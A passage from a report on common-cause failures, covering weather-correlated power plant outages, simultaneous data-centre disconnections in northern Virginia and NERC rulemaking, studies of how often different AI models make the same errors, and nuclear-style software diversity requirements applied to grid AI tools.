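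Temperature mattered for every type of generator, especially for gas and diesel plants in the cold and nuclear plants in the heat. The researchers tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2015 and predicting outages from 2016 to early 2018. Its predictions were considerably better than the standard method's.

In a third paper, Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020) calculated what this meant for PJM's purchases. Allowing for temperature raised the estimate of the spare capacity PJM needed for 2018–19 from 15.9% to 22.9% of peak demand. PJM had bought 26.6%, so it had enough despite the error in its method. The same error could have left a region with a smaller surplus short of capacity.

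### Two winter storms and a slow rule

In February 2021 a severe freeze hit Texas and the south-central states. A joint FERC and NERC inquiry counted 1,045 generating units that broke down, lost output or failed to start. ERCOT ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. In December 2022 another storm left the eastern grid with 90,500 megawatts of unplanned outages at once, and operators in the south-east had to cut off customers. Frozen equipment and gas shortages were major causes both times.

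FERC had proposed a planning rule in June 2022, between the two storms, and issued it as Order 896 in June 2023. According to a FERC notice (2025), the order required NERC to write a standard for planners. They would build test cases from past heat waves and freezes or from weather projections, and study how the grid performs in those cases, including which plants would be available. They would also draw up corrective plans for certain failures. The order also required NERC to cover generator and line outages that happen together because of the weather, a possibility the standard adequacy method had left out.

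NERC submitted the resulting standard, TPL-008-1, in December 2024. FERC approved it on 20 February 2025, and its requirements take effect in stages from 1 April 2026. Planners must complete an assessment at least once every five calendar years. FERC expects the paperwork to cost the country's 266 transmission planners and planning coordinators about $1.2 million a year in total, not counting any new lines or equipment the studies show are needed.

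The first requirement came more than 12 years after the January 2014 freeze and five years after the Texas blackouts. Other rules came sooner, including standards that require plant owners to prepare for cold weather. TPL-008-1 covers the transmission network and does not set how much capacity regions must buy. PJM separately changed how it calculates that amount, under a plan that FERC accepted in January 2024. It now simulates how weather affects outages and gives less credit to types of plant that tend to fail when the risk of a shortage is greatest.

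### Data centres that disconnect together

Second, planners had always assumed that a short circuit would disconnect few customers beyond those on the faulty equipment, because thousands of separate homes and businesses do not switch off together. This assumption has failed for data centres.

Computers tolerate only brief dips in voltage, so a data centre has batteries that take over within a fraction of a second, backed by generators. Its owner decides how bad a disturbance must be before the site disconnects from the grid. Some controls count dips and switch the site to backup power after several in a minute. Repeated dips are fairly common, because after a fault the grid's equipment automatically switches the line back on to test whether the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again at every site nearby.

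Suppose that 60 data centres of 25 megawatts each stand in one area, and that each disconnects in one fault out of 50. The average loss is 30 megawatts per fault whether or not their settings are alike. With unrelated settings, more than five sites disconnect together in only about one fault in 800. If all the settings are identical and all the sites experience the same voltage dip, all 1,500 megawatts disconnect in one fault out of 50.

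Northern Virginia lost roughly 1,500 megawatts of load on 10 July 2024. Savalia (2026) reports in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that NERC found six faults came in quick succession and the customers' own protection disconnected all of that load. A similar loss followed on 17 February 2025.

The largest such event PJM had seen came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation of preliminary findings from PJM and the utility Dominion, traces it to a wire that pulled out of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. As designed, the protection equipment cleared the fault in two to three cycles, about a twentieth of a second, and the line then tried to reconnect. It tripped again, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of that demand raised the voltage, and about a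 minute later another 1,099 megawatts dropped off the grid. The net drop was about 3,800 megawatts, which is less than the sum of those two figures.

Reliability engineers would call the first wave a common-cause failure and the second a cascade. The fault was the root cause, and similar sensitivity to voltage was the coupling factor. The coupling was strong but incomplete. Dominion puts the maximum demand of the two main data-centre areas at about 6,400 megawatts, so at least about 60% of their load disconnected, even if both areas were at peak demand.

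Nobody lost power, and frequency rose only to 60.092 hertz. PJM had 30 minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit and did so in nine, and customers returned to the grid within half an hour. But the events had more than doubled in size in two years. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres, "They should not disconnect from the grid." PJM compares the problem to an earlier one with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also tripped during minor disturbances until the industry changed the settings. PJM had adopted voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

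### From voluntary actions to standards

NERC's existing standards bind grid companies and power producers, not data centres. NERC began by warning the companies that serve data centres. It sent them recommendations in September 2025 and concluded from their answers that most lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a Level 3 alert. Level 3 is NERC's strongest kind of alert, and this was only the third it had ever issued.

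The background paper in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says that NERC had analysed numerous sudden losses of computing demand since 2022, in both the eastern and Texas grids, and that planning studies had predicted none of them. It lists seven actions for grid companies:

1. Collect detailed data on each data centre, including its protection settings and backup supply.
2. Study every year how much more of this demand an area can take before it becomes unstable.
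3. Repeat the studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or takes on a different kind of computing.
4. Test new sites before they start normal operation.
5. Correct weaknesses on the grid side, so that a properly cleared fault does not cut off data centres.
6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres.

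The second action departs most directly from the old assumption. The draft alert in the same paper calls for planners to identify single contingencies that would make many data centres disconnect from the grid at the same time, and to add the combined loss to their simulations. This treats the loss of dozens of separately owned sites as one event, as TPL-001-5.1 already does for the loss of two circuits on one tower.

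The "Essential Actions" are voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026) explains that companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer 33 questions by 3 August, but face no penalty for taking none of the actions.

Binding rules are on the way. NERC had started work on a standard in the spring, and on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC set a deadline of 31 December for the first phase because it wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" had provided (FERC, 2026). The industry passed the proposed standards in a final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would cover sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel,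 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

The first phase deals mostly with connection requirements and data for simulations. It does not specify what disturbance a data centre must ride through, the setting that caused the disconnections. Wharton expects that requirement in a standard in 2027. Meier (2026) notes in *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* that NERC must also file a plan for its further standards by 1 March 2027. A rule on the cause of the first big Virginia event will therefore come about three years after the event at best. That is much faster than for the power plants, but the same area had two more large disconnections in the meantime.

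### What carries over to shared models

In both cases the information about each component was accurate. Plants did fail about as often as their records suggested, and each data centre followed its own settings. The error was in combining the components as if they were independent. An operator that checks only a forecasting tool's average accuracy before buying it could make the same mistake, because the average does not show whether the tool will fail on the same afternoon as neighbouring operators' tools.

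An analyst could apply the shuffling test to forecast errors with little change, by shuffling each operator's error records separately and checking whether large combined errors were more common in the real records than in the shuffled ones. They almost certainly would be, because neighbouring operators share weather. To find out what a shared model adds, the analyst would need something like the 2019 method, with the model's name and version included alongside temperature as conditions that affect every user.

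Anyone can look up the temperature in Virginia on a given night, but perhaps only the vendor knows which upstream model an operator's tool was using then. NERC's researchers could study power plants because reporting had become mandatory, but nobody collects comparable records of errors in AI tools.

The records would also be short. Gas plants have similar trouble with cold each winter, so outages from 1995 can help predict those of 2018. Even with two decades of data, only 1,047 of the 1,845 generators had enough recorded failures and recoveries for the 2019 paper's forecasting test. A new release of an AI model can remove old errors and introduce others, which makes past performance a weaker guide. If severe freezes struck a region at random, once every four years on average, and operators replaced their model every 18 months, about two in three models would never be in use during a freeze.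 Testing models on past freezes would only partly make up for this, because the next freeze may differ from those on record.

Data centres are the closer comparison in some ways. There too, the shared weakness was in equipment that grid companies did not own and whose settings they often did not know, and it could change without notice. The third action in NERC's alert is a new study whenever a site changes its settings, and the natural equivalent for AI would be a new test whenever a vendor changes its upstream model. But an engineer who obtains a data centre's settings can simulate what it will do when the voltage drops to a given level for a given time, whereas no equivalent list of settings shows which inputs a language model will get wrong.

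Distance also protects the grid less from a faulty update to a shared model, which does not weaken as it spreads the way a voltage dip does. The disconnections of July 2026 were concentrated in two clusters in northern Virginia because the voltage dip faded with distance.

Shared models look easier to repair. Protecting hundreds of plants against the cold takes years and a lot of money, whereas a vendor may be able to restore an earlier version of a model in hours. But someone has to notice the problem first. When the data centres disconnected in July 2026, staff in PJM's control room saw an imbalance of more than 3,900 megawatts within a minute. A forecast error of the same size, spread over five operators and a whole afternoon, would produce no such signal.

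## How often different AI models make the same errors

Moving some operators to another company's model protects them only if the new model makes different errors. Most research on shared errors tests language models on exams, because researchers can mark thousands of answers automatically. A few studies are more relevant to operators because they compare AI models that forecast the weather or the output of solar panels.

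### Language models on exam questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models, mainly using their answers on two public leaderboards, which rank models by exam score. One leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

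On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picking.

A few pairs of models made nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Two utilities using tools built on those models would in effect have shared one model, and they could not have known this from their suppliers' names.

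More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 74% of the time. A shared developer added only about 2 percentage points. Among the open models on Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. A buyer can therefore infer something about shared errors from the supplier's name, but how much depends on which models are on offer.

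Random picking is a weak comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter one. The study gave 38 models ten sets of exam questions, five times each. For every pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly the wrong answers attracted models in general. On its scale, 0 means no more shared wrong answers than chance would produce, and 1 means the most possible. Pairs typically scored around 0.14.

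They also measured how similar the models' writing was by checking how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed two models' texts together. The pairs with the least in common scored 0.086 for shared errors, and those with the most in common scored 0.167. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than chance would explain. However, the correction for chance is incomplete because it uses each model's overall error rate, so errors that coincide only because a question is hard still count as excess.

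Comparisons between accurate models need another correction, because two good models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of questions, and they pick the same wrong option on about 0.1%, so chance agreement is about 81.1%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (90 − 81.1)/(100 − 81.1), or about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if their final answers differ.

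Goel and colleagues measured similarity among 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies are not independent, because both used answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard.

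Chen, whose study of 67 models appeared earlier, also measured on a smaller scale how much worse it is to share one model than to use different ones, which the figures above do not show. When the best model answered the same hard exam questions repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of 0.80 between attempts, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for the effective number, three copies of one model count as 1.15 independent models, and three different models count as 1.63. Using different models helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent.

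### When every model fails

An operator with several tools is most exposed when all of them are wrong. As described earlier, all 67 of Chen's models missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. The models came from 21 providers. Chen ran similar tests on other tasks, and the intervals are wide because joint failures were few:

| Task | Every model wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
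|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | Up to about 3% |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The mathematics tests used all 67 models, the programming test 18 and the multiple-choice science test 52. With fewer models, all of them are more likely to fail, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

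The written science test reused questions from the multiple-choice test with the options removed. No multiple-choice question was missed by every model, but 10 of the 79 written questions were. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, all of them would be wrong on only about one question in three million. A control-room assistant usually has to write its answer rather than choose from a list, so multiple-choice exams probably understate how often a set of such assistants would all be wrong.

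Some of the joint failures may be grading errors. The best single model in Chen's study scored 83.6% on MATH-500, although leading models had been scoring above 90% on that benchmark since early 2025. The automatic grader may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Chen had replaced an earlier grader that penalised wordy models. Five language models graded the written science questions, and they could have made the same errors as one another.

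Some models can also choose the same wrong answer while others get the question right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting missed some of these correct answers. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

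In an earlier comparison of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that every model missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

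### Forecasting questions and simulated markets

Forecasting real events is closer to an operator's work than taking exams is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result.

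This correlation is less alarming than it looks, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them independently scatter their forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Both forecasts will nearly always be too low for events that happen and too high for events that don't. The forecasters' errors will therefore have a correlation of 0.86, even though they share no particular flaw. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

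The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community's forecasts had about half the squared error of the models' forecasts, so people following the news, at least, could have avoided much of the models' error. Spiro gave the models only each question's title and background, and newer models have since replaced all three.

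In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven language models trade in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The rest of their trading had an average correlation of about 0.5 between models, and the correlation was higher between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

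That last result is weak evidence that the provider is irrelevant. Seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to detect a modest effect, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Chen's larger sample did show a small effect. On one mix of exams, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a provider's family of models and 0.46 between families. On a harder mix, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

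Ross and colleagues then simulated a market to see when correlated behaviour does harm. With neutral commentary, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The researchers also tested false commentary, telling every model that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the typical pricing error was five to seven times what it had been with random traders. Each run used copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

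### Weather and solar forecasts

Operators use weather forecasts to predict demand as well as wind and solar output. Traditional weather models solve physical equations, while AI weather models learn from records of past weather. Several companies and weather agencies now produce AI weather models.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI weather models, including ones from Microsoft, NVIDIA and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most of the researchers work for the trading arm of the energy company RWE. They ran every model from the same 30 starting dates, then divided the squared error of the ten models' average forecast by a typical model's squared error. This ratio would be 10% if the models' errors were independent. For temperature near the ground, it was about 56% one day ahead and stayed above 53%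 for 15 days. The inverse of the one-day ratio gives the effective number of independent models, which was about 1.8.

The study also covered two storms that led to power cuts, the Texas freeze of February 2021 and the eastern storm of December 2022. Five days ahead, all ten models underestimated the most extreme cold. For each additional standard deviation the temperature departed from normal, they underestimated the departure by another 0.34 to 0.56 of a standard deviation. Operators using any of them would have tended to expect too little heating demand, and too few frozen power plants, at the same time. The error is smaller a day ahead, when operators make many of their decisions about which plants to run.

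Garg and colleagues attribute most of the shared error to the unpredictability of the atmosphere. They may be right, but they left out physics-based models, so their results can't show whether the shared errors came from weather nobody could have predicted or from a weakness AI models share.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, did compare the two kinds. They tested temperature forecasts at 130 British sites in the winter of 2024–25, using ECMWF's AI model, ECMWF's physics model and a physics model from the Met Office, Britain's weather service. A blend of two forecasts improves on the average of their separate scores to the extent that the forecasts differ. Two days ahead, the improvements were:

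| Blend | Improvement from differences between the models |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's AI model and ECMWF's physics model | About 9% |
| ECMWF's physics model and the Met Office's | About 11% |
| ECMWF's AI model and the Met Office's | About 12% |

ECMWF's two models work very differently, yet they gained the least from being combined, probably because ECMWF trained the AI model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that it had produced with its physics model. However, the differences between the blends are small, and the Met Office model's much finer grid could also make its errors different. Blends that included the Met Office model were more accurate overall, mainly because it was the best of the three models over Britain at most lead times. The blend of all three was the most accurate.

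Two studies found that different AI models made errors in the same direction in particular kinds of weather. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both forecast temperatures that were too low before American heat waves, in every season except winter. Operators relying on different models would both have expected too little demand for air conditioning. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model both forecast too much rain from atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain. Two American physics-based forecasts had a different pattern of errors. But the AI models were much better at predicting where the heaviest rain would fall, scoring about 0.61 a day ahead compared with 0.22 to 0.24 for the physics-based forecasts. An operator that gave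 up AI forecasts to avoid the shared error would lose that accuracy.

Models that forecast power output from the weather may also share errors. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, built five models to forecast the output of a small solar array at a vehicle-charging station in Southampton, England. When they trained the models on earlier data and tested them on later days, combining all five reduced the typical error by only 3% compared with the model that had looked best before the test. This small gain suggests that the models made many of the same errors. All five used weather data from the same source, which sometimes showed an overcast sky while the panels were producing power. The study covered only one tiny site, and local clouds have much less effect on the total output of a region.

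Other electricity research offers similar evidence, though it doesn't measure joint errors directly either. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) reports that different machine-learning models made highly correlated predictions, which can limit the benefit of combining them. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026), which used data from a transmission system, found that combined forecasts improved mainly when the individual models were diverse, and that a simple average or median worked well.

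For demand forecasts, the most relevant shared models would be time-series foundation models, which companies train on many kinds of numerical records so that they can forecast a new series with little or no extra training. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) tests such models on the demand, wind and solar output of one system operator. There seems to be no published comparison of several operators that use the same model. Such a comparison would be needed to measure how often their forecasts are wrong at the same time.

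### Why different models err alike

The most common explanation for shared errors is overlapping training data. Large language models all learn from much of the same public internet, so a misconception that is widespread online can end up in all of them. The ECMWF comparison supports this explanation because the models it compared used very different methods but data with a known common origin.

Similar training methods can produce similar errors even when the data differ. Many AI weather models learn by minimising their average squared error. When such a model is unsure whether tomorrow will be 10 degrees below normal or only 4, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is somewhere in between. These models therefore tend to forecast extremes that are too mild, whichever company trained them. Garg and colleagues found that training choices mattered more than the type of neural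 network for errors in extreme weather. Developers of language models commonly use human ratings to make answers more helpful, and Spiro suggests that this could give different models similar tendencies. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on mistakes along with abilities. This may explain pairs such as the Google and Writer models, but Kim and colleagues could not check. It is unlikely to explain all the shared errors, since nearly all the pairs they studied shared more wrong answers than random picking would produce.

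Models tend to get the same hard questions wrong even if they have nothing in common, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Difficulty better explains why two models get the same question wrong than why they choose the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy.

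Mistakes in an exam's answer key could partly explain why better models appear to share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in a four-option exam, and that models make independent mistakes. Two models that truly answer 60% of questions correctly will give the same answer on 35% of the questions marked wrong for both, barely more than the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. For two models that truly answer 95% correctly, the figure is 87%, because most of their shared "errors" are questions that both answered correctly but the exam marked wrong.

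Errors that models share are hard to distinguish from flaws in the test questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. The models gave their shared wrong answers very consistently, so asking them again would seldom have exposed the mistake. The paper lists training biases, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible explanations. The sample was too small to establish that the overlap exceeded chance.

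Faulty answer keys can't explain all the errors that models share. Ross and colleagues' market experiment had no answer key, and its more capable models still behaved more alike. The British weather study checked its forecasts against measurements from weather stations.

### Applying the evidence to operators

Exam studies give every model the same questions, whereas two operators' tools usually process different outage reports and make forecasts for different customers. A shared model may make an error on one operator's report but not on the other's. Error correlations from these studies therefore probably overstate how often two operators' tools will be wrong together, whether they use the same model or different ones.

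Exams also count answers as right or wrong, while operators care about the size and direction of an error. When two models choose the same wrong option in a legal exam, their error has no size or direction, unlike a forecast that is 400 megawatts too low. The weather studies are more informative here because they show errors in the same direction, especially in extreme cold.

Errors can be less correlated when forecasters work differently. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that separate teams used to forecast Covid-19 cases in the United States. The models fell into a few families, with error correlations often above 0.95 within a family but much weaker, and sometimes negative, between families. Combining the models improved accuracy by 34%, compared with a theoretical 97% for unbiased models with independent errors. The gain was smaller because so many of the models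 were similar and many were probably also biased.

Most of the language models in the 2025 studies are now out of date. The pattern has held for at least some newer models, because Chen tested models released up to mid-2026 and Tieman and Markou's set included GPT-5.6. But rising correlation doesn't necessarily mean more joint errors. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both are wrong on 8.8% of cases. If their successors are each wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 3.1%, a drop of almost two thirds even though the correlation has doubled. However, when one of the newer models is wrong, the other is also wrong 62% of the time, compared with 44% for the older pair, so a second model is less useful as a check on the first.

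These measurements also change the earlier example of five operators sharing reserves. In that example, half the variance of each operator's forecast error came from the weather forecast, with a correlation of 0.6 between operators, and half came from the demand model. For illustration, suppose Chen's exam figures applied to demand models, so that errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between copies of the same one. If all five operators moved from different models to a shared one of equal accuracy, the typical error of their combined forecast would rise from 780 to 872 megawatts, or 12%. If the different models' errors had been independent, it would have risen by 31%, from 663 megawatts. Because different models make many of the same errors, sharing one adds less error than it would if their errors were independent, and switching from one shared model to five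 different ones removes less.

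## Diversity requirements and whether different models satisfy them

Other industries use diversity requirements, which are rules that redundant systems must differ in design, supplier or method so that one flaw does not disable them all. US nuclear regulators have had one for software since 1993. A grid regulator could write a similar rule for AI, but different AI models share many errors, so two tools can fail together even if they differ in name, maker and programming language.

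### What has to differ

A rule could require models to differ in supplier, design, data or method. "Data" here means both the records a model was trained on and the readings it receives in use.

| What differs | Example from grid work | What the two systems may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Two companies each sell a demand forecast | The upstream model, its training data and the weather service |
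| Design | The forecasts use upstream models from different developers | Much of the training data, and the weather service |
| Data | Each forecast uses a different weather service | The upstream model |
| Method | One forecast comes from a neural network, the other from a formula relating demand to temperature | The weather service, and a mistaken idea of what to forecast |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, points out that changing vendors removes only part of the overlap between tools. Even tools that use different methods still work from the same specification. If an operator needs peak demand but asks two tools for the average over an hour, both can answer correctly and still leave the operator short of power.

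### The nuclear rule

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when a measurement goes out of range. It usually has several identical channels so that one can fail without disabling the system, but identical channels share any flaw in their design.

Regulators worried about such failures before nuclear plants used software. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, asked manufacturers to examine their designs for them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which its staff use to review digital systems. General Design Criterion 22, a regulation, now requires designers to use techniques such as different principles of operation "to the extent practical". Another criterion requires two independent systems, with different design principles,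 for controlling the nuclear reaction. One must use control rods, and in many plants the other adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.

Software made the problem more urgent. According to a 1994 NRC report, engineers could usually assume that any common failure in analogue equipment would come from slow processes such as corrosion or wear. But identical copies of a program can all fail at the same moment. In a 1992 draft that the National Academies later quoted, NRC staff called software design errors "credible common-mode failures", using an older name for common-cause failures.

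The resulting policy has four points. Its 1993 wording comes from the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, and its current wording comes from Veil (2023), *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

| Point | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The applicant must show that it has dealt with the control system's weaknesses to common failures | The same for the whole facility, in as much depth as the risk deserves |
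| Analysis | It must analyse each assumed common failure during every accident in the plant's safety report, using realistic assumptions | It may use this method, an analysis based on risk, or both |
| Backup | If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing that function or another one | The plant needs a different means only if the failure is significant to its risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate |
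| Manual control | The control room must have displays and controls that are independent of the safety computers and different from them | The same, or another approach that is equally safe |

Criterion 22 is a binding regulation, and the policy sets out what the NRC requires of applicants for a licence, a change to a licence or approval of a design. The 2024 guidance is not compulsory, but an applicant that departs from it must explain how its alternative meets the regulations.

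Suppose a plant wants to replace the ageing electronics in its four protection channels with four identical computers. For each accident in the safety report, such as a broken coolant pipe, the owner has to assume that a hidden software flaw disables all four computers just when the accident happens. The owner then has to identify a backup that would still keep the plant safe, which could be a separate shutdown system already on site, new equipment, or an operator who has time to press a button. The owner also has to document why the same flaw is unlikely to affect the backup. A less important system, such as the one that cools the control room, would get a simpler review.

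Since 2023 the owner has also had the option of showing that the common failure would add little to the plant's overall risk. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked for this flexibility on behalf of the NRC's staff, including the possibility of having no diverse automatic backup. The NRC has perhaps the best-known diversity requirement for software of any regulator, and it made that requirement less strict after thirty years of experience.

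The NRC treats rare failures differently from FERC, which left a serious but rarely recorded failure of grid protection on the list of extreme events. The NRC also considers common-cause software failures unlikely, so it allows realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. But it still makes applicants work out the consequences, on the grounds that ordinary design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are. Shared AI models have almost no failure record on the grid, so in this respect they are more like the nuclear case than a sticking circuit breaker.

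The policy also usefully lets the backup do a different job from the system that failed. A grid operator worried about its AI forecast might protect customers better with spare plants that staff can start by hand, guided by live measurements of demand, than with a second AI forecast.

The guidance also covers computers that act when they should not. According to the guidance, if emergency cooling starts only partly but the display shows that it started fully, an operator may take longer to resolve the problem than if nothing had started. A plausible but wrong AI forecast is harder to deal with than an AI outage for much the same reason.

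Aircraft makers also use diversity. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) names aircraft control alongside nuclear protection as an example. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each containing three different makes of processor, but their programs all come from the same source code. This protects against a flaw in one type of processor, but an error in the source code could reach every computer.

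### Two suppliers and one upstream model

Suppose a grid regulator requires every control centre to check planned outages with two programs from separately certified suppliers. One supplier writes its program in C++ and the other in Rust, and they have different owners, engineers and testers. But both suppliers use the same upstream model to write their date-handling code, which treats every day as 24 hours long. They also use it to write the tests, none of which covers the 25-hour day in autumn when the clocks go back. Both programs pass certification. On the night the clocks change, both show a 1,000-megawatt plant returning from maintenance an hour before it does.

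Each supplier could truthfully document its separate ownership, staff, programming language and test team. Established standards for checking software have a similar gap. Under IEEE 1012, a widely used standard, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions yet license the same model and so share its blind spots.

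The NRC's guidance is stricter than a rule requiring two suppliers. If an applicant relies on diversity within a system, the different parts must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them. A coding model that both suppliers use seems to count as such a tool. The guidance also rules out shared resources whose failure could disable a safety function. This seems to include a model that two forecasting tools call while they run.

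But the reviewer has to know about the model first. A finished program may contain no trace of the model that helped write it, and the two suppliers have no reason to compare their tools. The NRC also lacks a dependable way to measure how different two systems are. In its guidance, the NRC mentions a method for scoring diversity but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that an applicant should not rely on it alone.

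Applicants can also satisfy the guidance by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs, so that no hidden flaw could remain. Engineers can do this for a very simple device, such as one with 20 on-off inputs, which has about a million combinations before counting sequences. They cannot do it for a program that reads outage reports in free text.

Ghanem proposes measuring independence instead of inferring it from company names. For one system that writes software and another that checks it, the measure is

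coincident-failure ratio = share of the writer's own faults that the checker misses / share of independently planted faults that it misses

If a checker misses 10% of the faults that engineers planted but 30% of those that the writing model produced, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The ratio may differ between kinds of fault, and Ghanem recommends measuring it again whenever either model changes. The paper contains no experiment. Its central claim, which it presents as a hypothesis, is that AI systems sharing a model fail together across writing, defending and testing software. Researchers have measured a narrower effect, how often separately written programs fail together.

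### From 27 students to 48 AI programs

In the best-known measurement, from 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program used a set of radar points to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random ones. Versions failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, for the reasons Eckhardt and Lee had described. A follow-up study traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometry.

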